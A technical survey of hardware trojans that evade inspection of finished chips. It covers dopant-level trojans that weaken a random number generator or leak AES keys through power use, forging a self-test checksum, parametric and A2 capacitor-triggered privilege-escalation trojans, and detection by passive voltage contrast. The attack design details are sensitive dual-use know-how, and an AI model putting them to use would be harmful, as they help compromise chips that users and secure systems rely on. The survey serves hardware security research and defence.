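# Hardware trojans that evade inspection of finished chips

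## How a chip is made, altered and inspected

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It can leak a secret key, give an ordinary program the powers of the operating system, or make the chip wear out early, and software updates cannot remove it. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published a warning about military reliance on chips from foreign factories, and the first trojan designs followed around 2008, as Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues recount in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013).

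The problem arises because most companies that design chips own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, because almost none of them could afford a modern production line. The 2016 paper *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues) cited a forecast of $20 billion up front for a line that makes the smallest transistors. The designer gets back a sealed package whose internal structures are too small for visible light to resolve. Inspectors of finished chips try to establish whether the contents match the design. This is even harder when the chip belongs to someone else, for instance when one party wants assurance about the processor running a counterpart's AI agent. The most thorough inspection destroys the chip, so the inspector can only examine other chips and infer from them what the one in use contains.

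### Transistors, dopants and cells

A transistor on a digital chip is a switch controlled by a voltage. Pure silicon conducts poorly, so the foundry adds small amounts of impurities, called dopants. Dopants such as phosphorus add spare electrons and make a region n-type, while dopants such as boron leave gaps that electrons can move into and make a region p-type. An n-type transistor has two n-type regions, the source and the drain, surrounded by p-type silicon. The gate, a line of polysilicon, runs over the strip between them. A high voltage on the gate pulls electrons into the strip and connects the source to the drain, while a low voltage leaves them disconnected. A p-type transistor has a p-type source and drain in an n-type "well", and it conducts when the gate voltage is low.

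An n-type and a p-type transistor together make an inverter, about the simplest logic circuit. The p-type transistor sits between the supply voltage, which stands for 1, and the output. The n-type transistor sits between the output and ground, which stands for 0. A single input wire runs to both gates. When the input is 1, only the n-type transistor conducts, and the output drops to 0. When the input is 0, only the p-type transistor conducts, and the output rises to 1. Both transistors depend on their dopants to switch. The wrong dopant in a correctly shaped region turns a transistor into a permanent connection or a permanent break without moving any wires. The trojan that Becker and colleagues designed uses this principle.

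Designers build large chips from standard cells instead of drawing each transistor. A standard cell is a ready-made layout for a small function, such as an inverter or a flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit), and design software places many thousands of copies on a chip. The cells in a library have the same height, so they fit into rows. Several layers of metal wiring lie above the transistors. The lowest layer usually connects the parts inside a cell, and the higher layers connect cells to each other. Vertical metal connections called vias join one layer to the next.

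Inspectors also look for vias. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used scanning electron microscope (SEM) images taken from the back of the chip. In these images vias are bright dots, the insulating trenches between transistors are grey, and the silicon underneath is dark. The pattern of dots usually identifies the cell, but the researchers found some cells with different functions and nearly the same pattern.

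### From layout file to packaged chip

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency Cyberagentur, follows a chip design through the whole supply chain. The design begins as a written specification. Engineers express this in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and software translates their code into a netlist, a list of cells and the connections among them. Another program then places every cell and routes every wire. The result is the layout file, a drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII. Some companies carry out these last steps themselves, while others give them to an external design house, which often also adds test circuitry, such as chains of registers through which a tester can read the chip's internal state.

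The layout file is used to make a set of masks, each a stencil with the pattern of one layer. The foundry uses the masks to build the layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon with room for many copies of the chip. An assembly plant then cuts the wafer apart and seals each chip into a package with electrical contacts. Equipment makers solder the packaged chips onto circuit boards, and the finished devices pass through distributors and shops to their users.

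All chips made from one set of masks share the same pattern, so an attacker who alters a mask changes every chip the foundry makes with it. Swapping chips in a warehouse affects only the ones the attacker can reach.

### Where a change can enter

Someone could insert a trojan at any of these steps. At the design stage, it could come from bought-in circuit blocks, dishonest employees or the design software. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) analyses software supply-chain attacks on the design tools. Trojans can also enter through the cell library. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) generated working trojans from compromised standard cells, so that a netlist could look correct even though it contained a compromised cell.

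After the design is complete, an attacker can tamper with the layout file while it is being sent to the foundry or stored there. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the files, acting alone, can exchange a cell, and normal production will carry the change into silicon. The foundry itself can change far more, including the dopants. During packaging or shipping, the simplest attack is to replace the whole chip. The trade in counterfeits shows that fake chips do get through. In 2010 US authorities charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling counterfeits. Becker and colleagues note that many of these chips were meant for systems such as train brakes and the radar of F-16 fighters.

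Most research on inspecting finished chips assumes that the layout file is clean and that any trojan is inserted later. On that assumption, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) names outsourced manufacturing and transport as the main threats. This report uses the same threat model from here on. Inspectors can then look for trojans by comparing the chip with its layout, but a chip that accurately reproduces a layout already containing a trojan will pass every such comparison.

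The threat model still leaves open how much the attacker can do, and researchers make different assumptions. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can add circuits in the empty spaces of the layout but cannot enlarge the chip or move what is already there, and who does not know which tests the customer will run. Dorschel and colleagues assume an attacker who can only swap one cell for another from the same library, because they consider no practical defence feasible against a foundry with unlimited freedom. A good result against one of these attackers therefore does not carry over to the other.

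Most trojans have a trigger, which waits for a condition, and a payload, which does the harm. The condition should be so rare that neither normal use nor testing will produce it by chance. Yang and colleagues write that a more selective trigger usually needs more circuitry, which is easier to see and measure. Their trojan, A2, avoids this problem with a trigger that stores charge in a capacitor and fits into a single cell. A trojan made only of changed dopants adds nothing that a microscope could find, but it has little room for an elaborate trigger, so testing is more likely to expose it.

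### Three kinds of check

A functional test feeds the chip inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Every manufacturer already does this to find defects, and it doesn't harm the chip. The test reveals a trojan only if an input happens to set off the trigger and the payload then changes an output. Testing every input is impractical. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a tester that ran a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years. Engineers therefore choose inputs that exercise the gates in the design, which don't include the trojan's gates. Some payloads also leave the outputs unchanged. Researchers at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) built a demonstration chip that leaks bits by varying its power consumption.

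Side-channel fingerprinting relies on that kind of physical trace. The inspector measures a chip's power use, signal delays, radiation or heat and compares the readings with those of reference chips. Extra circuitry draws some current and slows some wires even while its trigger is idle, so the method can detect a trojan that has not been activated, and it again leaves the chip unharmed. But chips made from the same masks differ slightly, and this process variation can hide a small trojan. Becker and colleagues put the smallest detectable trojan at three to four orders of magnitude below the size of the design. On a chip of ten million gates, a trojan of fewer than roughly a thousand gates would therefore be likely to escape. This is a rule of thumb from 2013, but the trojans of most interest here are much smaller than that.

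Physical imaging shows the chip's structure directly. In the standard method, a laboratory delayers the chip by polishing or etching away one layer at a time, photographs each layer with an SEM, and compares the pictures with the layout file. Added wires and transistors show up very reliably, but dopants usually do not, at least in routine imaging. The process is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip. Non-destructive methods could in principle check every chip, but Dorschel and colleagues describe the present choice as awkward because X-ray tomography has so far depended on a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, for its light source, and infrared imaging resolves less detail.

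### Why a golden chip is hard to find

Fingerprinting compares a chip with a reference, usually a golden chip, which the inspector knows to be free of trojans. When Becker and colleagues presented their work in 2013, they wrote "How to get it?" beside the reference chip on their slide about side-channel comparison.

A functional test cannot certify a golden chip, for the reasons above. A fingerprint cannot either, since it needs a golden chip for comparison. Delayering can come close, but it destroys the chip. The laboratory then has good evidence only about the destroyed chip, though it would like to treat others from the same production run as equivalent. Comparing those remaining chips with each other does not help much, because a change in the masks would appear in all of them and their fingerprints would agree.

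A simulation of the design can replace the golden chip, though Becker and colleagues warn that circuit simulations are often not accurate enough for this. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a method that uses electromagnetic measurements and needs no reference. Imaging has an advantage because its reference is the layout file, which the customer already has.

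### The record of real cases

As of December 2026, no foundry is publicly confirmed to have put a trojan into a chip. Becker and colleagues stated in their 2013 slides that nobody had found a "real" hardware trojan and that all examples came from academia. Ten years later, Sisejkovic and colleagues still knew of no reports of trojans in the wild. The industry association SEMI calls trojans a "tangible, not theoretical" threat, but it bases this on the number of entry points and the weakness of standard tests.

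It is debatable how reassuring this is. A well-made trojan has no noticeable effect in normal use, and few buyers pay to have a chip delayered, so a successful trojan could easily go unnoticed. But most attackers have cheaper options than corrupting a foundry, and the known cases are consistent with that.

The literature often treats two older stories as conclusive evidence. The first is a "backdoor" that a research team reported in a military-grade chip. *ATTRITION* (2022) lists it alongside two trojans that researchers built in silicon as demonstrations, to show that the danger is practical. The manufacturer disputed the report, and in any case a foundry would not be responsible for a backdoor in the original design. The second is Bloomberg's 2018 "Big Hack" story about spy chips on server circuit boards, which met with scepticism, according to *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware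 and Software Trojans* (2023). Hiding chips on a circuit board is nevertheless feasible. In *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), the German research institute IHP describes how it hid extra chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's main board, where microscopes and even X-rays barely showed them.

The well-documented attacks happened after the chips had left the factory. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) cites the allegation, from Edward Snowden's disclosures, that the US National Security Agency intercepted communication equipment in shipment to install backdoors. In October 2026 thieves emptied about 315 accounts whose owners kept their cryptocurrency keys on Ledger hardware wallets. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) puts the loss at about $102 million, while *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (Zorz, 2026) puts it at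 $93 million. The wallets came from an authorised reseller and contained an added circuit. Ledger suspects that resellers bought from illegitimate sources or resold returned devices. A buyer in Germany who found implants in two wallets from a large electronics chain believes that Ledger's own supply chain is compromised.

In a case involving Ledger's competitor Trezor, the attackers replaced the chip itself. Antipov (2026) reports in *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы* that the hardware specialist Joe Grand examined two Trezor wallets from unofficial sellers. In both, a substitute had replaced the original microcontroller. Instead of generating a random recovery phrase, it gave the buyer one of about a dozen that the thieves already knew. The substitute passed the Trezor software's check for genuine firmware by first presenting a copy of the real firmware and then handing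 control to the altered version.

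## A trojan made only of changed dopants, and how it was made visible

An inspector can find an implant in a hardware wallet by spotting an extra part or a wrong chip. In 2013 Becker and colleagues investigated how little a foundry would have to change to insert a trojan. Most earlier trojans were extra circuits written into a design's source code. To add one to a finished layout, a foundry would have to find free space and route new wires. One earlier trojan worked at the layout level by changing the concentration of dopants to make the chip age faster, but an attacker could not predict when the chip would fail and could do little except break it. Like that trojan, the 2013 design adds no transistors or wires, but it can weaken or leak encryption keys.

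### Fixing the output of a gate

Suppose an attacker wants an inverter's output to stay at 1 whatever the input is. The n-type well around the inverter's p-type transistor sits at the supply voltage. In normal operation, the transistor's p-type drain and the well form a junction that conducts in only one direction and keeps the two electrically separate. Becker and colleagues dope the source and drain n-type instead, which removes this junction. The drain's metal contact, which is also the inverter's output, is then permanently connected through the well to the supply voltage.

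That change alone is not enough, because an input of 1 would still switch on the n-type transistor and pull the output towards ground. The attacker therefore also puts p-type dopant under that transistor's source contact, which leads to ground. The contact then connects to the surrounding p-type well instead of the source. This leaves no path from the output to ground, so the output is always 1.

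The metal, polysilicon, wells and active area (the area that receives dopants) keep their original shapes, and only the dopant masks differ. Mirror-image changes fix an output at 0. An attacker can also dope only part of the active area, which makes the transistor effectively narrower and so weaker.

Foundries can make such changes. Some companies already sell chips with misleading dopants, so that a competitor who photographs the layers will reconstruct the wrong circuit. Becker and colleagues cited this practice as evidence that their trojan was feasible.

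### A weakened random number generator

Factory tests check for gates stuck at 1, so the attacker needs a place where a stuck gate does not look like a fault. Becker and colleagues chose a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Intel had published a good deal about this generator, including how the company tests it.

Software uses such random numbers as encryption keys. The generator collects unpredictable bits from a noisy circuit and condenses them into seeds. A part called the rate matcher then turns each seed into one or more random numbers of 128 bits, up to a limit of 512. It uses the standard cipher AES and two registers of 128 bits each, a key K and a counter c. To produce an output r, it computes:

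c ← c + 1, then r = AES_K(c)

Afterwards it encrypts the next two counter values and combines the results with K and c, so the next output starts from a different state. A new seed also changes both registers. Someone who knows neither K nor c has one chance in 2^128 of guessing r.

The trojan sits in the flip-flops that store the two registers. It replaces all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c with constants chosen by the attacker. The rate matcher still runs as before, but r can now take at most 2^n values, so an attacker who knows the constants can guess r with probability 1/2^n. With n = 32 there are about 4.3 billion candidates, and an ordinary computer can try them all in a minute or so. To everyone else the numbers look random, because AES gives unrelated outputs even for inputs that differ in only a few bits.

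At n = 32, the attacker has to fix 224 flip-flops. Each contains 32 transistors, and the attacker alters four of them, so the whole trojan consists of 896 altered transistors. The other 28 in each flip-flop keep switching with the input, which keeps power consumption close to normal and makes the trojan harder to find by fingerprinting.

Becker and colleagues ran the outputs for n = 32 through the random-number test suite from NIST, the US standards institute, and the outputs passed every test. This is limited evidence of stealth, because the suite looks for statistical patterns in a stream of bits and does not check whether a 128-bit number repeats. With only 2^32 possible outputs, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 numbers, or 1.2 megabytes of data, compared with about 2 × 10^19 numbers for a sound generator. A tester looking for this trojan could therefore detect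 the n = 32 version almost immediately.

The attacker can choose a larger n, but the attacker's own search grows with 2^n, while the tester's grows only with 2^(n/2). At n = 64, the tester needs about five billion numbers, or roughly 80 gigabytes, while the attacker must search 1.8 × 10^19 candidates.

### Getting past the self-test

Intel left the usual test circuitry out of the generator because a thief could use it too. Instead, the generator tests itself whenever the processor powers up. It disconnects the noisy circuit, feeds in a fixed sequence of bits and lets the rate matcher produce four outputs, 512 bits in total. It then reduces these to a 32-bit checksum and compares that with a value built into the chip, so a trojan with arbitrary constants would fail the test.

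However, the attacker knows the fixed sequence and can simulate which checksum any choice of constants would produce. Each choice has one chance in 2^32 of producing the right checksum. Becker and colleagues put the average effort at 2^32/2 = 2^31 tries, a little over two billion, which takes 36 minutes at a million tries per second. (For independent random tries the average would be 2^32, but a factor of two hardly matters here.) The resulting trojan passes the self-test, which still catches ordinary defects and so arouses no suspicion.

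Each bit added to the checksum doubles the work of this search. By the same calculation, a checksum of L bits takes 2^(L−1) tries. A 64-bit checksum would take 9.2 × 10^18 tries, or about 290,000 years on the same computer. A million such computers would need three and a half months, so a determined state might still manage it. A 128-bit checksum would make the search infeasible for anyone.

Comparing all 512 output bits directly would be better still. With n = 32, the attacker chooses 224 constant bits, which allows 2^224 different trojans. The chance that even one of them reproduces 512 prescribed bits is about 1 in 2^288.

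These measures protect only against an attacker who does not alter the self-test. The same kind of dopant change could permanently disable the self-test's error signal. Becker and colleagues decided against this because a self-test that never reported a defect would look suspicious. An attacker could avoid that problem by changing the built-in reference value instead, if the circuit that stores it allows it. In his conference slides, Becker concluded that built-in self-tests are good at finding defects but poor at finding trojans.

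In a reply to the paper on a cryptography mailing list, Perry Metzger (2013) called on chip makers to give users access to the generator's raw output. Software could then turn the raw bits into random numbers itself, bypassing the rate matcher. Raw output alone would not reveal this trojan, because the altered flip-flops come after the noisy circuit.

### Two gates that leak a key

The second trojan changes only the chip's power consumption, not its logic. It targets an S-box, the part of AES that substitutes one byte for another, and leaks the key to someone who measures the chip's power use. In this kind of attack, called power analysis, the attacker predicts the power use for each possible value of part of the key and checks which prediction best fits the measurements.

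The S-box that Becker and colleagues chose uses a logic style designed to resist such attacks. It computes every signal together with its opposite, so the number of 1s stays the same whatever the data, and it resets its gates to 0 between steps. A random "mask" bit decides which wire of each pair carries the true signal.

The researchers altered two small gates inside a single AND gate of this design. Normally, in each small gate, either a network of p-type transistors pulls the output up or a network of n-type transistors pulls it down, never both at once. The researchers swapped dopants to turn two of the p-type transistors into permanent connections to the supply voltage, and weakened the remaining ones by narrowing their doped area. For one input pattern, both networks now conduct, and current flows straight from the supply to ground. The n-type network is stronger, so the output stays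 close to 0, the correct value.

For the AND gate as a whole, this happens when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, regardless of the mask bit. In simulation, Becker and colleagues found that the gate then used about 120 femtojoules instead of about 67. For all other inputs it used slightly less energy than before. The delays hardly changed, so the attacker can use the altered gates even where timing is tight.

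Someone who knows about the altered gates can predict when the extra current will flow for each guess at the key. On simulated power measurements, the prediction for the correct key reached a correlation of 0.9971, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same attack on the unaltered S-box did not reveal the key. Becker and colleagues also tried three common power attacks that require no knowledge of the trojan, which worked no better on the altered S-box than on the original. They had chosen which gate to alter by simulating all 512 combinations of input and mask bit, looking for a location that would help only the trojan's owner.

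The correlation would be lower than 0.9971 on a finished chip, because the simulation covered only the S-box and many other circuits would add noise. The owner could compensate by taking more measurements. Because the extra current is steady, the owner can also measure after most of the switching has died down and add up the signal over time.

Becker and colleagues designed and simulated both trojans but fabricated neither. They used an openly available cell library for a 45-nanometre process, whereas Intel made Ivy Bridge in a 22-nanometre process with a different, fin-shaped transistor. The simulations therefore show that the generator's logic is vulnerable, but not how a foundry would alter Intel's actual transistors. The researchers thought the hardest part in practice would probably be reverse-engineering the design and learning how the customer tests it. Neither trojan has a trigger,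 so both are active from the moment the chip powers up. They are protected because only the attacker knows the constants or the location of the altered gates.

In *CRESS*, Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) rated the power-leak trojan with a scoring system based on interviews with specialists. The trojan scored 4.16 out of 10, with 7.4 for its impact but only 4.0 for how easily an attacker could exploit it. A more conventional trojan that leaks data from a processor chip scored 4.15.

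The paper also repeats the claim that scanning electron microscopy cannot detect changed dopants, yet it lists as a countermeasure "passive voltage contrast", which uses a scanning electron microscope. The claim holds for ordinary images, which show the shapes on a chip, whereas passive voltage contrast shows how well different parts of the chip conduct.

### Making dopants visible

Becker and colleagues had acknowledged that a dedicated setup might one day identify dopant types, but they thought it impractical for a design with millions of transistors. Sealy, Castell and Wilshaw (2000), in *Mechanism for secondary electron dopant contrast in the SEM*, had already described a growing use of electron microscopes to map dopants. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), a team from Mitsubishi Electric and Ritsumeikan University, applied a technique from failure analysis, the search for the causes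 of faults in chips, to dopant trojans. They reported in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that they could tell the dopants apart.

Dopants are difficult to see directly because there are so few of them, in the team's example one atom for every 242 silicon atoms. Passive voltage contrast instead detects an electrical effect of the dopants. The laboratory first polishes the chip down to the contact layer, where small metal plugs rest on the sources and drains of the transistors. The microscope then scans a beam of electrons across the surface. The beam knocks other electrons, called secondary electrons, out of the material, and a detector counts them. Spots where it counts more electrons appear brighter in the image.

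At certain beam energies, more electrons leave the surface than arrive, and the surface becomes positively charged. This charge pulls some of the secondary electrons back before they reach the detector, so the spot looks darker. Electrons from elsewhere in the chip can flow in and reduce the charge. A contact on a large conducting region receives many of these electrons and looks bright, while a contact on a small region stays charged and looks dark.

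The size of that region depends on the dopants. P-type silicon in a p-type well conducts down into the p-type substrate, the main body of the chip, so the contact above it looks bright. N-type silicon in a p-type well has a junction beneath it that blocks the supply of electrons, so its contact looks dark. Contacts in an n-type well have a brightness between these two, because they can draw electrons from the well, but another junction separates the well from the substrate.

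Sugawara and colleagues recorded these shades at different magnifications:

| Dopant and well | Where it normally occurs | 1,500× | 6,000× to 30,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-type in n-well | p-type transistor | white | dark grey |
| n-type in n-well | connection to the n-well | black | light grey |
| n-type in p-well | n-type transistor | black | black |
| p-type in p-well | connection to the p-well | black | white |

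At 400× and below, they saw no usable difference. At 6,000× they could distinguish all four combinations.

Even 1,500× magnification should be enough to reveal the altered inverter. The trojan puts n-type dopant where the p-type transistor should have p-type, so contacts that should look white would look black. Detecting a trojan that altered only n-type transistors would require the higher magnification, because at 1,500× both kinds of contact in a p-type well look black.

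The table also shows that the same shade can indicate different dopants. P-type contacts in an n-well are the brightest at 1,500× but the second darkest at higher magnifications. In an image of a memory chip on the microscopy reference site GlobalSino, they are again among the brightest. *Passive Voltage Contrast for Dopant Calibration* (Johnson, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a silicon sample with known dopants by researchers from the microscope maker Zeiss and the chip maker Infineon. The contrast depended very strongly on the energy of the beam and on the distance between the sample and the microscope's lens. A detector more sensitive to slow electrons gave useful images over a wider range of settings.

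An inspector therefore needs a reference imaged under the same conditions. A chip contains many copies of each standard cell, so the inspector can compare them with each other, and a copy with the wrong pattern of shades should stand out. This would work less well if the attacker had altered most of the copies. The inspector would then have to compare the shades with the dopants specified in the layout file.

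### The test chip and the cost of a full search

The chip that Sugawara and colleagues examined contained an anti-copying device rather than a trojan. Shiozaki, Hori and Fujino had designed the device on the same principle and described it in *Diffusion Programmable Device* (2014). It is a small circuit that can act as an AND, OR, XOR or other gate, depending on four stored bits. The choice of dopant fixes each bit at 0 or 1 without changing the visible layout. Shiozaki and colleagues had the device made in a 180-nanometre process and confirmed that it worked. Nobody had fabricated the 2013 trojans, but there was now a working chip in which dopants alone determined the logic.

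The test chip contained ten versions of the device, with ten copies of each. The versions were hardly distinguishable under an optical microscope, but the electron microscope revealed all four combinations of dopant and well. Sugawara and colleagues also tried a focused ion beam, which scans the surface with ions instead of electrons. It distinguished the combinations only partly, but well enough to detect the hidden circuits.

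This is direct evidence that completely swapped dopants can be visible, but the task was easier than a real inspection. The researchers knew which device to examine and where it was, they had many copies, and the 180-nanometre process was already old. An inspector looking for a trojan would have to search a whole chip without knowing whether it contained one.

The effort required for that search depends mainly on the number of images. Inspectors who compare a chip with its layout already photograph the metal layers, but for this search they must also photograph the contact layer. At 1,500× magnification, the contact layer requires about as many images as the lowest metal layer. Distinguishing all four combinations requires four times that magnification. Each image then covers a sixteenth of the area, so the laboratory needs up to 16 times as many.

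In the 2015 journal version of their paper, Sugawara and colleagues estimated how many images an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates would require. The circuit would occupy roughly 0.41 square millimetres in the 180-nanometre process. It would take 77 images at 1,500×, or 5.16 per thousand gates, and about 1,230 at the higher magnification. The team expected the estimate to scale to more advanced processes, where smaller gates require higher magnification.

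The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists typical microscope settings, including images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 10 microseconds per pixel, which works out to 10.5 seconds per image. If the number of images per gate stays the same for larger chips, imaging the contact layer of a chip with ten million gates would take about six days at the lower magnification and 100 days at the higher one. For a billion gates, the figures are 1.7 years and 27 years. These estimates include only scanning time, on a single microscope.

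A laboratory can shorten the search by using more microscopes or by examining only the most sensitive circuits. The AES circuit would take less than four hours even at the higher magnification, and a random number generator is another obvious candidate. But the attacker may have chosen a different part of the chip, and the power-leak trojan changes only two gates. In *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware*, Vijayakumar, Patil and colleagues (2019) classify passive voltage contrast as low-cost but slow when a chip has millions of transistors.

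Preparing the chip can also cause a false negative. *Trojan-D2* (Parvin, Goli and colleagues, 2023) warns that the chemicals used in delayering can corrode the chip and remove the part that the attacker modified. The paper makes this point to support its own non-destructive method and does not say how often such damage occurs. A careful inspector would notice a damaged area and could examine the same place on another chip from the same masks. However, voltage contrast needs a clean, even surface because it relies on small differences in brightness, which damage can also produce.

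### Changes that leave the dopant type alone

Passive voltage contrast identifies the type of dopant under a contact. An attacker could keep the correct type but change its amount or the area it covers. In each gate altered by the power-leak trojan, two of the p-type transistors have swapped dopants, which should show up clearly. The others have the correct dopant in a smaller area, and their contacts should look much the same as before as long as that area still surrounds the contact. The chip that Sugawara and colleagues examined stored bits through fully swapped dopants, so the experiment does not show whether an inspector could detect a partly doped transistor.

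*Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2014) describes trojans that use only such gradual changes, made to the concentration of dopants and the size of the doped area in selected transistors. The chip works correctly at its normal supply voltage. When the attacker lowers the voltage by 20 percent, the altered transistors cause an error with a probability of 0.001. In a full simulation of a chip running the cipher PRINCE, around five such errors were enough to reconstruct the secret key. The lower voltage triggers the trojan, which adds no circuitry to the chip.

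*A Design Methodology for Stealthy Parametric Trojans* (Ghandali, Becker and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar trojan that works by delaying signals. It slows down logic paths that the chip uses very rarely, so when an input sends a signal along one of them, the signal arrives too late and the result is wrong. The attacker again adds no gates, but can still choose a fairly selective trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to set off.

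An attacker can also change the dopants in the channel, the strip of silicon under the gate. This can make a transistor conduct permanently or switch at a different voltage. Passive voltage contrast examines the source and drain, but for the channel Vijayakumar and colleagues recommend recording the faint light that transistors give off as they switch. This technique costs more. It also requires a working chip, so an inspector could not use it on one already polished down to the contacts.

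Infrared light might reveal some of these changes without destroying the chip. In *LAT-UP*, Parvin, Goli and colleagues (2023) simulated how a laser would reflect from the altered gate in the power-leak trojan, including the transistors with a narrower doped area. The simulated image differed clearly from that of a normal gate. But the result depends on a value they assumed for the reflection from swapped dopants, and they did not test it on a real trojan. They wrote that they knew of only one method that could detect swapped dopants in a logic gate, the one by Sugawara and colleagues.

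### Fin-shaped transistors

In the transistors described so far, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon. In the transistors of advanced processors, the channel runs through a narrow upright fin, with the gate wrapped around it. These fins are far smaller than anything on the 2014 test chip, but electron microscopes can resolve them. In *Voltage Contrast Within Electron Microscopy*, Vickers, Freeman and Leslie (2023) show the individual fins of a commercial chip that was made in a process below 10 nanometres and that they had opened from the back. They also describe the use of voltage contrast to follow signals of up to 2 gigahertz on running modern chips.

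To find a dopant trojan, the inspector would also have to identify the dopant type of each transistor. A contact's brightness depends on the size of the conducting region beneath it, and this region has a different shape in a fin. In fin transistors, foundries also commonly grow the source and drain as separate crystals, using silicon-germanium for p-type transistors. A swap might change the material as well as the dopant, which could make it easier to detect. An attacker who altered only the dopant concentration would avoid changing the material.

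Recent work has made dopant imaging more systematic on simpler samples. The Brno University of Technology's *Utilization of secondary electron contrast for dopant analysis* (2025) describes a procedure for measuring dopant contrast with one type of electron microscope, developed mainly on a cross-section of four layers with different dopant concentrations. Johnson and colleagues also used a calibration sample. Such measurements help an inspector choose settings and could eventually help to detect changes in concentration. Logic chips are harder to inspect because their contacts are tiny, close together and connected to many different structures. A convincing test would repeat the 2014 experiment on a chip with fin-shaped transistors and include partly doped transistors whose locations the inspectors don't know.

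## A2: an analog trojan the size of one logic cell

The dopant trojans that Becker and colleagues designed have no trigger. A common kind of digital trigger counts occurrences of a rare event and fires after a set number. Yang and colleagues designed such a counter for comparison, and it took up 91 cells and 382 square micrometres. Their own trojan, A2, uses a capacitor to count instead. Its trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about a thirtieth of the counter's area. A2 lets an ordinary program take full control of a processor.

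### A capacitor in place of a counter

A capacitor stores electric charge, and its voltage rises with the amount it holds. The A2 trigger has a small capacitor, C_unit, and a larger one, C_main. The trigger's input connects to a "victim wire" chosen by the attacker. While this wire is at 0, the small capacitor charges up to the supply voltage, VDD. When the wire switches to 1, transistors disconnect the small capacitor from the supply and connect it to the large one, and charge flows between them until both have the same voltage. Each time the wire switches from 0 to 1 and back, a little charge therefore moves into the large capacitor.

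If the large capacitor starts at a voltage V0, the two capacitors together hold a charge of C_unit × VDD + C_main × V0. Dividing this by their combined capacitance gives the new voltage, and subtracting V0 gives the increase:

ΔV = C_unit (VDD − V0) / (C_unit + C_main)

Suppose that C_main is ten times C_unit, the supply is 1 volt, the trigger fires at 0.5 volts and no charge leaks. Each toggle then closes one eleventh of the remaining gap between the large capacitor's voltage and the supply voltage. The first toggle adds 0.091 volts and the second adds 0.083. After n toggles the capacitor is at 1 − (10/11)^n volts, which is 0.487 volts after seven toggles and 0.533 after eight, so the trigger fires on the eighth.

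A detector circuit compares the large capacitor's voltage with the threshold. In the chip they made, Yang and colleagues used a Schmitt trigger, which switches on at one voltage and off at a lower one, so the trojan stays active a little longer once it has fired.

The first idea was a standard circuit that feeds a fixed current into one capacitor whenever the wire is at 1. But a capacitor that fits into a logic cell is so small that the current would have to be a few billionths of an ampere, and a current that weak varies greatly with temperature and from chip to chip. In the final design, the size of each step depends on the ratio of two capacitors, which is much easier to control. The step size also doesn't depend on how long the wire stays at 1.

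### How leakage limits and resets the trigger

Charge constantly leaks out of the large capacitor. In the example above, a toggle that starts at 0.45 volts adds 0.05 volts, just reaching the threshold. If the capacitor loses 0.05 volts or more between toggles, its voltage never gets past 0.5, however long the toggling continues. The wire therefore has to toggle above some minimum rate for the trigger to fire. Just above that rate, the trigger needs more toggles to fire.

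Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris (2019), in *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design*, simulated the circuit with the same ten-to-one ratio in a 15-nanometre process with fin-shaped transistors. The victim wire had to toggle about 26 million times a second to fire the trigger, which took 665 nanoseconds, or about 17 toggles, at that rate.

Leakage also resets the trigger. The capacitor loses its charge within microseconds, so only a dense burst of toggles can build up enough charge to activate the trojan. When the burst ends, the voltage falls and the trojan switches off. A digital counter, by contrast, keeps its count, so a few rare events each day could eventually set it off by accident.

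Balancing the leakage was the hardest part of the design, because leakage changes steeply with temperature and differs between chips. If the capacitor leaks too fast, the attacker can't fire the trigger, and if stray currents charge it, the trojan could fire unprompted. Yang and colleagues used a 65-nanometre process because it was cheap, although it suited the trojan poorly. Its gate insulation is thinner than in older processes and leaks more, while newer processes use different materials to reduce this leakage.

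### From the trigger to the privilege bit

A2 targeted the OR1200, an open-source processor that can run Linux. One of its flip-flops stores the privilege bit, which is 0 while an ordinary program runs and 1 in supervisor mode, the mode reserved for the operating system. A program that can set this bit to 1 can read and change anything on the machine.

Flip-flops usually have an extra input that forces them to a fixed value when the system restarts. Yang and colleagues inserted one gate into the wire to this input, so the trigger can force the privilege bit to 1. The restart signal has no strict timing requirements, and the added gate does not disturb normal operation.

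The victim wire has to be almost inactive in normal use but easy for the attacker to toggle. In simulations of the processor running a mathematics program, about 3 percent of its wires were almost inactive. Yang and colleagues chose the wire that signals a division by zero. Ordinary software rarely divides by zero, but an attacker can write a program that does so repeatedly. On the OR1200, a division by zero only sets a flag and does not alert the operating system.

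A2 also has a two-stage version, which fires only when two capacitors are full at the same time. Its victim wires indicate whether a division is signed or unsigned, and the attacker's program alternates between the two. Normal software is even less likely to produce this pattern.

A real attacker at a foundry would have to find these wires in a layout file that contains no names. Yang and colleagues had prepared the layout themselves, so they already knew where the wires were. They did show that an attacker can find the privilege bit in a nameless netlist by simulating test programs that change it at known times. Their chip is therefore strong evidence that the trojan works, but weaker evidence about how easily a foundry employee could place it.

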